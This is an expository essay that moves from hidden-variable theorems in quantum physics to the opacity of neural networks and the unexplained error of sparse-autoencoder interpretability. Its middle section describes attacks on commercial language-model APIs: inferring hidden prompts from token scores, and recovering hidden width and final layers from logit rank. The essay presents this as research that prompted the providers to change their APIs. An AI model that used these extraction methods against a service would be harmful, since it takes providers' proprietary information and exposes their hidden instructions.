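Giving the photons odds instead of fixed answers would not help. As long as each photon's odds depend only on what it carries and on its own filter, we could imagine rolling the dice in advance and adding the results to its list of answers. Leegwater (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for Parameter Independent hidden variable theories*, sets out the two locality conditions behind Bell's result, and the derivation needs one more. It excludes hidden variables that meet all three:

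- *Setting independence*: the hidden variable has no correlation with the filter settings. An experimenter can try only one setting per side on each pair, so she has to assume that the pairs she tests at one combination resemble those she tests at another.
- *Parameter independence*: given the hidden variable, the odds on one side do not depend on the setting at the other.
- *Outcome independence*: given the hidden variable and the settings, the odds on one side do not depend on the result at the other.

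Bohm's theory survives because it violates parameter independence. Quantum theory satisfies parameter independence but violates outcome independence. A theory could also give up setting independence, for example by having a common cause in the past control both the photons and the experimenters' choices. Ghirardi and Romano set such theories aside, quoting an earlier warning that anyone who allows such conspiracies has given up discovering laws by experiment.

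Experiments since the 1970s have almost always agreed with quantum theory, but the early ones left two gaps. A signal might have had time to travel from one side to the other, or the photons that the detectors caught might have been unrepresentative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* dates the first tests free of both problems to 2015. In one of them, Bas Hensen, Ronald Hanson and colleagues in Delft used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Light takes about 4.3 microseconds to cover that distance, and each side chose its setting and recorded its result in less time. The researchers also counted every trial, so no selection could distort the figures. In 245 trials they found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. Under local hidden variables, the chance of a result at least this extreme was at most 3.9%. That would be weak evidence by itself, but groups in Vienna and Boulder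 reported much stronger statistical evidence from photons in the same year.

Einstein and his colleagues wanted a fuller description in which distant measurements change nothing, but this is therefore impossible unless setting independence fails. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether this means that particles really influence each other at a distance. *Kolmogorovian Censorship, Predictive Incompleteness, and the Locality Loophole in Bell Experiments* defends an alternative, which treats the quantum state as incomplete until the measurement is specified. On this view, Einstein was right that the state leaves something out, but what is missing is a fact about the apparatus rather than a hidden part of the particle.

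### Colbeck and Renner's theorem

Bell's theorem leaves room for a hidden variable that satisfies parameter independence but not outcome independence. Such a variable might improve predictions only a little, for instance by letting someone guess correctly three times out of four where quantum theory gives even odds. In *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, Colbeck and Renner (2010) claimed to rule out even a small improvement. Colbeck said in *Fair Dice*, the Perimeter Institute's announcement of the result, "If quantum theory is correct, then it is also complete." Their argument assumes both that quantum theory is correct and that experimenters can choose their settings freely.

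The central step uses the same photon pairs. Suppose that some extra information gives the left-hand photon a chance *p* of passing at 0°. The right-hand photon at 22.5° gives a different result only 14.6% of the time, so its chance of passing can differ from *p* by at most 14.6 percentage points, on average over all the pairs. Moving to the left filter at 45° and then the right filter at 67.5° adds up to 14.6 points each time. But a photon at 67.5° on the right gives the opposite result to one at 0° on the left all but 14.6% of the time, so its chance of passing must also be within 14.6 points of 1 − *p*. Hence *p* and 1 − *p* differ by at most 4 × 14.6, or about 58.6 points, and nobody can use the extra information to guess right more than about 79% of the time.

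With more settings, the steps are smaller. The chance of a mismatch falls roughly with the square of the angle, while the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of settings. If there are *N* settings on each side, the largest average difference is 2*N* sin²(π/4*N*), a formula given by Landsman (2015), in *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem*. It leads to these limits:

| Settings on each side | Largest average difference between *p* and 1 − *p* | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
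|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.586 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.402 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.123 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 51% |

Three settings are enough to exclude a hidden variable that predicts outcomes correctly three times out of four. As the number of settings *N* grows, the best success rate a hidden variable could have approaches 50%, which quantum theory already gives.

This assumes that the quantum predictions hold exactly. In a laboratory, each extra setting adds error. Colbeck and Renner calculate that eight settings work best if the measured correlations reach 98% of their ideal strength. By the same reasoning, the limit is then about 66%, so an experiment of that quality could exclude a hidden variable that was right more often than that, but not one that was right 60% of the time.

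### How free is "free choice"?

Each step of this argument needs parameter independence. The right-hand photon's chance at 22.5° has to be the same whether the left filter is at 0° or 45°, or the steps cannot be combined. Colbeck and Renner derived this from free choice rather than listing it as an assumption. They later defined free choice more fully in *A short note on the concept of free choice* (2013), where a choice is free if it has no correlation with anything outside its causal future.

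On the usual view of space and time, the result on the right is not in the causal future of the setting on the left. If the left setting is free, it must therefore be uncorrelated with the right-hand result or any extra information. The probabilities of that result and information then don't depend on the left setting, which is parameter independence.

Bohm's theory violates parameter independence, so Colbeck and Renner concluded that it violates free choice. Ghirardi and Romano object that parameter independence and free choice are different conditions. They imagine two measuring devices that exchange signals faster than light after both experimenters have chosen their settings and before either result appears. Both experimenters choose freely, but each one's choice is correlated with the other's result, so neither choice is free under Colbeck and Renner's definition.

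Colbeck and Renner reply that their definition matches Bell's idea of a free variable, one with implications only for events that light from it could reach. Ghirardi and Romano answer that a variable can have no implications for something and still be correlated with it. For example, a man's decision to carry an umbrella is correlated with the weather forecast but has no effect on it.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Colbeck and Renner themselves allowed that in a world with one universal time, a physicist might adopt a weaker definition, on which a choice is free if it is uncorrelated with anything earlier. Supporters of Bohm's theory usually think of free choice this way, and on that definition experimenters in the theory are free. Colbeck and Renner can fairly reply that experiments give no sign of a universal time, which is a reason to doubt Bohm's theory but doesn't prove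 that it denies free choice.

Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, add that the claim fails if nobody can access some of the added facts. Colbeck and Renner had required that someone could consult the extra information at any time. In Bohm's theory, particles have exact positions, but under normal conditions nobody can learn them precisely enough to make better predictions than quantum theory does. Anyone who did could send messages faster than light. So a theory can be more complete than quantum theory in Einstein's sense without helping anyone make better predictions.

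### Assumptions that remain

Leegwater accepted the criticism of free choice and rebuilt the proof with parameter independence as an explicit assumption. He concluded that any hidden variable that changes the odds, however slightly, must violate parameter independence. This result would still go well beyond Bell's theorem, because the proof does not need outcome independence.

The rebuilt proof depends on its step from entangled pairs to single particles with uneven odds. If a photon has a 70% chance of passing a filter, Colbeck and Renner in effect add another measurement that splits the two results into ten equally likely ones, seven for passing and three for not passing. They then treat the photon and the measuring device as an entangled pair. If extra information cannot change the odds of any of the ten results, it cannot change the 70% either.

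Landsman found that a rigorous version of the whole proof needed six assumptions, three of them technical conditions that quantum theory satisfies but a hidden-variable theory might not. He concluded that the theorem shows only that an informative extension of quantum theory has to meet certain constraints, not that quantum theory is complete. Hermens argues that Leegwater's version still assumes one of these conditions, *unitary invariance*, without stating it. Under this condition, a process that doesn't change the quantum probability of a result also doesn't change its probability given the hidden variable.

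A pack of cards shows why that is a strong assumption. The top card of a well-shuffled pack has an even chance of being red. If a dealer moves it to the bottom, the new top card also has an even chance of being red, so the odds are the same for anyone who hasn't looked. But someone who saw that the old top card was red goes from certainty to roughly even odds. Hidden variables could work the same way, and Hermens finds no good reason to assume that they don't. His own partial proofs cover measurements on one half of an entangled pair. He concludes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory proof for single systems in general.

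Later work has not closed the gap. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) concludes that quantum theory is empirically complete for *maximally entangled* pairs, which include the photons in the tables above. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) proposes weakening the assumption of free choice and extending quantum theory to a deterministic theory with better predictions.

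Treating a measuring device as a quantum system has also become more contentious. *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself* (Frauchiger and Renner, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which agents apply quantum theory to one another. One of them observes a result and has to conclude that another agent was certain of the opposite. This is a reason for care in extending quantum theory to larger devices, but it does not refute the earlier theorem, which applies quantum theory only to microscopic processes over short times.

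Bohm's theory escapes all three attempts to rule out hidden variables because it violates an assumption of each: von Neumann's rule about averages, Bell's locality, and the parameter independence in Colbeck and Renner's definition of free choice. Bell's result has held up best, largely because he made locality an explicit condition, so readers could see which theories he had left out. Von Neumann, like Colbeck and Renner, relied on assumptions that looked harmless, and critics had to work out what else those assumptions excluded.

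Each proof covers a definite class of additions to quantum theory, much as a tester's results cover only the devices in her fault domain, and the debate is now about whether that class was wide enough. A physicist who rules out influences faster than light has strong grounds for thinking that no local hidden variable is missing, but someone willing to accept such influences can still believe that every electron has an exact position that quantum theory omits.

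## What is opaque in a machine-learning model

Someone who downloads a neural network can look up every number in it but may still have no idea what most of them do. This differs from the case of the electron, where physicists cannot directly check whether it has an exact position that quantum theory omits.

A *neural network* is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. A small one might sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Each photograph is black and white and measures 100 dots by 100, so it enters the network as 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. These go to a layer of 500 neurons. Each neuron multiplies each brightness by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results, and adds one more number, its *bias*. The neuron outputs the total if it is above zero, and zero otherwise. This output is its *activation*. For example, a neuron with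 only two inputs, 0.2 and 0.9, weights of 3 and −1, and a bias of 0.5 has an activation of 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.2. Two final neurons combine the 500 activations into a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", and the higher score determines how the photograph is labeled.

This network has 5,001,000 weights and 502 biases. Nobody chooses their values. A training program starts with random values, runs the network on thousands of labelled photographs, and repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every photograph. Large language models, which produce text, combine the same components in a more complex arrangement with billions of weights.

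### A complete list of numbers

Suppose a firm publishes the weights and biases of the cat-and-dog network, along with the program that runs it. A reader can then show that no individual number is missing from the list, which the naturalist could not do for her moths. The program determines how many numbers the calculation uses. The reader can also feed in a photograph, do the arithmetic from the published list, and check that the result is the same two scores.

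An observer of a classical black box sees only its inputs and outputs. Someone with full access to a neural network can also see everything in between, but she doesn't know whether a given group of neurons responds to whiskers, pointed ears, or the sofas on which people tend to photograph their cats. She is like a surveyor who has the position of every brick in a house but no plan of the rooms. She has to work out from the bricks where the rooms are, and even if she were sure she had every brick, she couldn't be sure she had found every room.

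### The patient clerk

Philosophers first discussed this kind of opacity in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all.

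A clerk working through the network's calculation for one photograph by hand, eight hours every day, would finish in just under five years if each multiplication and its accompanying addition took her ten seconds. At the same speed, she would need about 32,000 years without sleep to produce a single word from a language model with 100 billion weights. On Humphreys's definition, the language model is essentially opaque to every human being, while the small network is opaque only to people who don't spend the time to work through it.

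After five years, the clerk has examined every step and found each one correct, but she still can't say why the network classified the photograph as a cat. Either the definition wrongly counts the network as transparent to her, or the multiplications are not the relevant elements.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what the elements are. The same computation can be divided into a few large steps or into single additions. The large steps seem relevant, but they are few enough that a scientist can easily learn their results. There are too many single additions to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Beisbart also asks whether knowing an element requires knowing that it exists, what function it has, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. These are close to the surveyor's grades of knowledge, and the clerk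 has all of them except knowledge of function.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque if a person cannot survey all the steps of its justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that the person cannot check the process's correctness by hand. The clerk has checked it by hand, so the repair does not help with her case. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This gives the right answer about the clerk but leaves open what she would have to find out.

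Defining opacity by the number of unknown parts works less well, because that number is meaningless until someone specifies the level of description. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defines opacity this way, as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine". The published network has no unknown elements if the elements are numbers, but perhaps hundreds if they are groups of neurons with a common role.

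Ratti (2026) reports in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys later revised his account for neural networks, locating their opacity in their *representations*, meaning whatever inside the network stands for features of the world. People design the architecture, but training constructs the representations. These are implicit and distributed, so no single number stands for whiskers. This revised account describes the clerk's difficulty much better than the number of steps does.

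### Secrecy, skill and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity. A firm or a state may keep an algorithm secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to read it, or the algorithm may work at a scale and in a way that don't suit human reasoning. For the cat-and-dog network, publishing the weights removes the first obstacle, and a programming course removes the second. The clerk has overcome both, so on Burrell's account only the third remains.

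A model can also be opaque only because it is secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps it secret, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. Disclosure would make COMPAS transparent to a competent reader, whereas the cat-and-dog network is already fully disclosed and is still opaque.

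Burrell ties opacity to a mismatch between a system and the people who look at it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from any limitation of the observer. The clerk's case does not settle the question. A mind that could hold five million numbers at once might see why the model labeled the photograph a cat, or there may be no explanation shorter than the calculation itself.

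### Three kinds of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

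Creel applies the scheme to an image classifier. Someone with the weights and the image can trace every neuron's response and predict the classification, so in one sense they know how the code works. But they do not know why the network succeeds, how much each neuron contributes, or why another network classifies differently, so Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency. Her account is the most useful one for the published network because it separates the knowledge that the weights supply from the knowledge that they do not.

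It also shows that the published list can be complete and still not cover everything that affects a result. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and nobody could find such an error by reading the program. A flipped bit in the computer that runs the cat-and-dog network could likewise make it label a cat as a dog, and the published weights would not show the error.

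Functional opacity also occurs outside machine learning, even in programs written entirely by people. Climate modellers join separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and add patches that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. Creel notes that with enough patches, it becomes unclear which algorithm the finished model carries out.

### How the numbers got there

Suppose the firm also publishes its training photographs and a copy of the weights after each of 100,000 rounds of adjustment. The reader has about 500 billion numbers and can replay the whole training history. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that she still may not understand it. They distinguish *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what patterns in the world a trained network has encoded, from *learning opacity*, which is not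 understanding how its weights changed during training. The process often surprises even its designers, who have full access to it. In grokking, for example, a network's performance on new examples improves abruptly long after it has mastered its training examples.

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature:

- The outcome can depend on tiny differences in the starting weights, just as a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side.
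- Each adjustment depends on the current weights and changes them, which affects the next adjustment.
- The path depends on the training data, so an explanation of one training run may not carry over to another.

Training could hardly work without these properties, so some of this opacity may be impossible to remove. That seems right for the detailed path of the weights, which nobody could have predicted without running the program. It is less clear for coarser facts, which may be explainable even when the details are unpredictable, just as a meteorologist who cannot say where it will rain in three weeks can still explain why winters are colder than summers.

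The distinction matters because we could resolve either kind of ignorance without resolving the other. An engineer might discover that forty neurons together detect whiskers without learning why training produced them, or might understand why training tends to produce such groups without being able to find them in this network.

### Models behind a service

Most people never see a network's weights. They send text to a company's computers, often through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and receive text in return. The system they use is much closer to the classical black box. It may also include other parts between the user and the network.

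The company may add instructions before the user's text. A separate filter may block some requests or answers. A router may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would do this. The model may also produce pages of reasoning that the user never sees. For some of its models, OpenAI hides this text but charges for it and reports its length, so a customer knows how long it is but not what it contains.

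A user often cannot tell which kind of hidden part she has encountered. If the service declines to answer a question, a filter may have blocked the question, a hidden instruction may have prohibited an answer, or the model may have been trained to decline. She can be confident that something causes the refusal, but to find out what, she needs either a statement from the company or some output that differs between the three cases.

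A user can sometimes infer a language model's hidden instructions from its outputs. At each step, the model gives a score to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Hidden instructions shift these scores. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) presents a method for inferring a hidden prompt from them. The method suits an API that reports the top token's score and lets the user add a bonus to any other token. If "cat" needs a bonus of 3 to match the top token, its score is 3 lower. The user can find the right bonus by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and 14 requests narrow a range of 16 to less than 0.001.

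### The width of a hidden layer

The same scores can reveal the size of a part inside the network. Just before a language model produces its scores, it has reduced the user's text to a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called activations. The length of this list is the network's *hidden width*. The last layer turns these numbers into 100,000 scores by multiplying and adding.

Here is a miniature version. The hidden width is 2, the two activations are *a* and *b*, and the vocabulary has four tokens with scores of *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. The user sees only the scores:

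| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The third row is the sum of the first two. The row for any other prompt she tries will also be a combination of those two, because two numbers determine everything in it. The *rank* of a table is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the others still there. This table has a rank of 2, and so will any larger one she collects, so she knows the hidden layer has a width of 2 without having seen it.

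She hasn't learned what *a* and *b* represent, or even what their values are. A network with activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and a last layer adjusted to match, would give the same scores for every prompt.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method on commercial models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) independently presented the same idea. In a real table, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and his colleagues therefore calculated how much each independent direction contributes to the table and looked for a sudden drop. With Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the number of substantial directions grew with each new prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048.

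They checked the method on six models of known width. It was off by at most 1 for five of them, but it gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide. They found that this was because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from the ambiguity just described. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

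The rank is only a lower bound on the number of dimensions in the hidden layer. Carlini and his colleagues assume that the network uses every dimension, which is usually safe but was wrong for GPT-2 Small. The eleven missing dimensions resemble the duplicate states in Moore's machines, since they are listed as parts but make no difference to the output.

Later work has brought the parallel with Moore's machines closer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built larger tables, with prompts down the side and possible continuations along the top. These tables too had approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models, and the researchers could generate an answer to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025)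 explains what an exact rank would mean. The rank never exceeds *d* if and only if a simple kind of model whose state consists of *d* numbers can produce the same scores. Like Myhill and Nerode's count of states, the rank gives the size of the smallest machine of a certain type with the observed behaviour, but the actual network may be built quite differently.

### After the companies closed the gap

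The 2024 method no longer works on most commercial services. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most of them now report only the score of the token they produce and no longer let users add bonuses. If a service instead shows the probabilities of its few highest-scoring tokens, the user can calculate the total probability of the rest, but not how it is divided among them. For example, if the top five total 93%, the other 100,000 or so share 7%. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) shows that the distributions consistent with what the user sees can then differ by as much as that 7%.

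Ellis and colleagues found a way to build the table from single scores. They feed the model nonsense, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and Arabic letters, so that almost any token may come next. They repeat each prompt many times, record each token that appears and its score, and keep only the tokens that appeared under every prompt they retain. The resulting table has no blanks, and its rank again indicates the width.

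They tried this on 32 public models. The estimated width was exactly right for four and within 10% for twelve, and the average error was 23%. At that error, a network 4,096 wide would look about 3,150 or 5,040 wide. They also estimated the depth and the total number of weights from how long each model took to begin its answer, which depends on the number of layers. For models with at least three billion weights, these estimates were off by about 53% on average. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights, which would cost over $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens. The companies' restrictions have therefore made these sizes harder to learn.

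In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) uses fragments of well-known texts instead of scores, and records how often a model continues them correctly. A model needs room to store what it has memorised, so good recall suggests a minimum size, and Nikolić claims only conservative lower bounds. Poor recall would not show that a model was small, since its makers might have trained it on other texts.

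All these methods rely on knowing what kind of system produces the outputs. If a router sends some prompts to a network 2,048 wide and the rest to one 4,096 wide, a table that mixes their scores can have a rank of up to 6,144, the sum of the two widths. A user who found that rank could correctly conclude that the service has at least 6,144 hidden dimensions, but would be wrong to attribute them to one network. The rank test would not detect hidden instructions, because they change the activations but not how many there are.

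### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A customer is in a better position if the company says it is serving a model whose weights are public, because she can run her own copy and compare. Suppose her copy answers a question with "yes" 60% of the time, a figure she can calculate from its scores. She asks the service the same question 1,000 times under the same settings. If the service is running the same model, she should get about 600 yeses, with a standard deviation of about 15. If she gets 500, she can be practically certain that something is different.

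One question is a weak test, because two different models may happen to agree on it. She can collect whole answers to many prompts from both the service and her own copy, and measure how much the two collections differ. To see whether chance could explain the difference, she pools the two sets of answers to each prompt and splits them at random into two groups, many times. If only one random split in a thousand produces a difference as large as the real one, she has strong evidence that the service does not match her copy.

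Such a result shows that a difference exists without identifying it. The company may have rounded the weights to save memory, added an instruction, changed a setting or substituted another model, and the number 500 is consistent with any of these. The customer could narrow the possibilities by making each change to her own copy and checking which one reproduces the service's answers, but she can only test changes that occur to her.

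A match is weaker evidence, because the company could use a cheaper model for only some requests. If the cheaper model says "yes" 50% of the time and handles one request in ten, she should expect 590 yeses in 1,000, which the genuine model could easily produce. Since the difference is a tenth as large, she would need about a hundred times as many samples to detect it as reliably. The company could also treat her particular prompts differently from everyone else's, in which case no number of repetitions would help.

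### Trusting what one cannot see into

Opacity may not matter as long as the answers are good. *Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. For example, a nurse can learn a patient's temperature from a digital thermometer without knowing how it works. Durán applies this view to computing as *computational reliabilism*, which he calls an "externalist epistemology of algorithms" in the subtitle of *Beyond Transparency* (2026). "Externalist" means that what justifies a belief may lie outside anything the believer is aware of.

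Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of this view with a hard case, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. It samples the incoming signal so sparsely that very different images fit the same data. Analysis is also slow. The collaboration published its first image in 2019 from 2017 observations, and a second image of the same black hole in 2024 from 2018 observations. A neural network could speed up the analysis, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may trust one without being able to interpret it, provided other methods independently check its results.

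They are less comfortable about using networks that depend on simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Scientists do not fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail, and a network trained on them could reproduce their faults. A second network trained on the same simulations would not provide an independent check.

The usual objection to reliabilism about opaque systems is that a track record covers only conditions like those in which it was compiled. Ratti describes *shortcuts*, in which a network achieves high accuracy using features that have little to do with its task. For example, a network may detect cancer from non-medical information accidentally left in the images.

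The cat-and-dog network could have the same fault. Suppose half of the test photographs show cats and half show dogs, with 95% of the cats indoors and 95% of the dogs outdoors. A network that responds only to the background will be right 95% of the time. If an animal shelter then uses it on photographs taken indoors, the network will label every animal a cat, and if half of them are dogs, its accuracy will fall to 50%. Testing it on a million more photographs from the original source would have confirmed the 95% without showing how accurate it would be at the shelter. The rule of three also applies only to cases from the same source as the tests.

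A reliabilist can correctly reply that the network was never reliable for indoor photographs, and that computational reliabilism claims reliability only within some range of conditions. But somebody has to choose the range. The shelter's staff could have described their pictures as "photographs of cats and dogs", on which the network had an excellent record, or as "indoor photographs of cats and dogs", on which it had a poor one. They would have had no reason to prefer the narrower description unless they suspected that the background mattered, and knowing what the network responds to would have given them that reason.

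The comparison with a nurse's thermometer is slightly misleading because the thermometer's makers know how it works, even if the nurse doesn't, and can warn her not to use it on a patient who has just come in from the snow. There may be no one who can give a similar warning about a neural network. Doboszewski and Elder's independent checks are the best substitute, because they test the results under the conditions in which people use them. But these checks are hardest to arrange where the network does something that no other method can.

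A company that sells access to a model may replace the model or change its instructions without telling customers. A customer's record of a thousand good answers may then come from a system that no longer exists. If the company publishes the weights, she can keep her own copy and be sure that they have not changed since she tested the model, even if she never learns what they do.

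## What interpretability methods leave unexplained

A customer who has her own copy of a model's weights won't learn much about what they do by looking at neurons one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a *direction*, a pattern of activations across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys methods for recovering these directions. One of the most popular is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to break the first one's activations down into *features*, which they hope will each correspond to a single concept.

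### Sparse autoencoders and their error

A sparse autoencoder usually works on one layer of a language model:

1. The model reads some text, and the researcher records the layer's activations at one token. This list of numbers, *x*, may have several thousand entries.
2. The autoencoder calculates a strength for each of its features. It may have millions of features, but it sets all except a few dozen or a few hundred of the strengths to zero. The features that remain are *active*.
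3. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as *x*. The autoencoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results. The total is its reconstruction of *x*, written SAE(*x*).
4. The researcher subtracts the reconstruction from the original. The difference, *x* − SAE(*x*), is the *reconstruction error*.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the error small while keeping few features active. The researcher then reads the texts that activate a feature. If they are all recipes, she labels the feature "recipes".

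Suppose *x* has only two entries, 2 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features:

| Feature | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.4 |

The autoencoder computes the strength of C by multiplying the matching entries of C and *x* and adding the products: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. If only one feature may be active, it keeps C, which is the strongest. The reconstruction is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), and the error is (−0.64, 0.48). The squared entries of the error add up to 0.64, and those of *x* add up to 20, so by this measure the autoencoder leaves 3.2% of the activation unexplained.

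The researcher knows more about this error than the surveyor knew about her missing 2 metres. She has its exact value and can add it back to the reconstruction to recover *x*. But she has no label for it, and it need not come from a feature she has failed to find. In this example, A at strength 2 and B at strength 4 would reproduce *x* perfectly, and the error arose only because the autoencoder could not use two features at once.

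### What the error contains

Interpretability researchers often call the error "dark matter", after the unseen matter that astronomers infer from the motion of stars. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied it in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The study used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and ignored the first 200 or so tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations.

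They then tried to predict the error from *x* with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of the entries of *x*. They chose the weights using 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest. Depending on the model, layer and autoencoder, the probes explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared size and 15 to 72% of the variance in the error's individual entries.

If the autoencoder's errors were random, the probes would have explained almost none of them. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn large groups of directions. Shi and colleagues warn that predictable errors aren't necessarily interpretable. Researchers can use a probe to predict an error and still have no feature to label.

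Engels and colleagues split the error into the part a probe could predict, which they call linear error, and the rest, nonlinear error. Larger autoencoders had less linear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error barely changed with autoencoder size when the number of active features stayed the same.

Larger autoencoders learn more features, so the features that smaller ones miss are probably in the linear error, the portion that shrinks as autoencoders grow. Engels and his colleagues tested this by training new autoencoders on each portion separately. These left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. Features from the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences fit the prediction, but they are small, so the nonlinear error could well contain some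 undiscovered features too.

If their account is right, the total error is a poor guide to how many features remain to be found. Some of the error may come from activity that no sum of a few directions can reproduce, such as a concept whose values lie along a curve. That activity still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced *x* with its reconstruction, the predictions got worse, and adding back either portion of the error improved them again, roughly in proportion to that portion's size.

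Engels and his colleagues also fitted a curve to the total error. Shi and colleagues give it for one layer of the larger Gemma model. With *d* features, the unexplained share of the variance is about

0.186 + 2.708 × *d*^(−0.317).

An autoencoder with 16,384 features would leave about 31% unexplained, one with a million would leave about 22%, and one with a billion would leave 19%. Nobody has trained autoencoders that large on this layer, and Shi and his colleagues stress that the 0.186 estimate comes from extending a curve beyond the data. That estimate does not show that every possible method would leave that much unexplained.

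Researchers can sometimes find a gap by checking a model's features against a list from outside the model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The model clearly had information about the other boroughs, though perhaps not as one feature each. Researchers knew which boroughs to look for because London publishes a list of them, but there is no such list of everything a language model knows.

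O'Neill and his colleagues tried to get a more complete list of features by focusing on a single field. They trained autoencoders only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose autoencoders of the same size. The medical autoencoders explained up to 20% more of the variance on medical text, and their error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. They concluded that an autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features a field like medicine requires.

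A lower reconstruction error is useful, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder has found every feature. For example, a feature might account for a tenth of the activation when it is active, but be active on only one token in 10,000. It would then make up about 0.001% of the total, and an autoencoder could omit it with no visible effect on the error. A small error rules out a missing feature only if that feature must make up some minimum share of the total, and the physicists' count of neutrinos has the same limitation.

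### Error nodes in attribution graphs

To explain how a model arrives at its answer, researchers need to know both what its features are and how they affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for tracing these effects. Researchers first train a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer does to its input instead of copying the layer's activations. They can then replace large parts of the model with transcoder features and draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer to a particular prompt.

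The replacement is far from perfect. For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Even in the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts.

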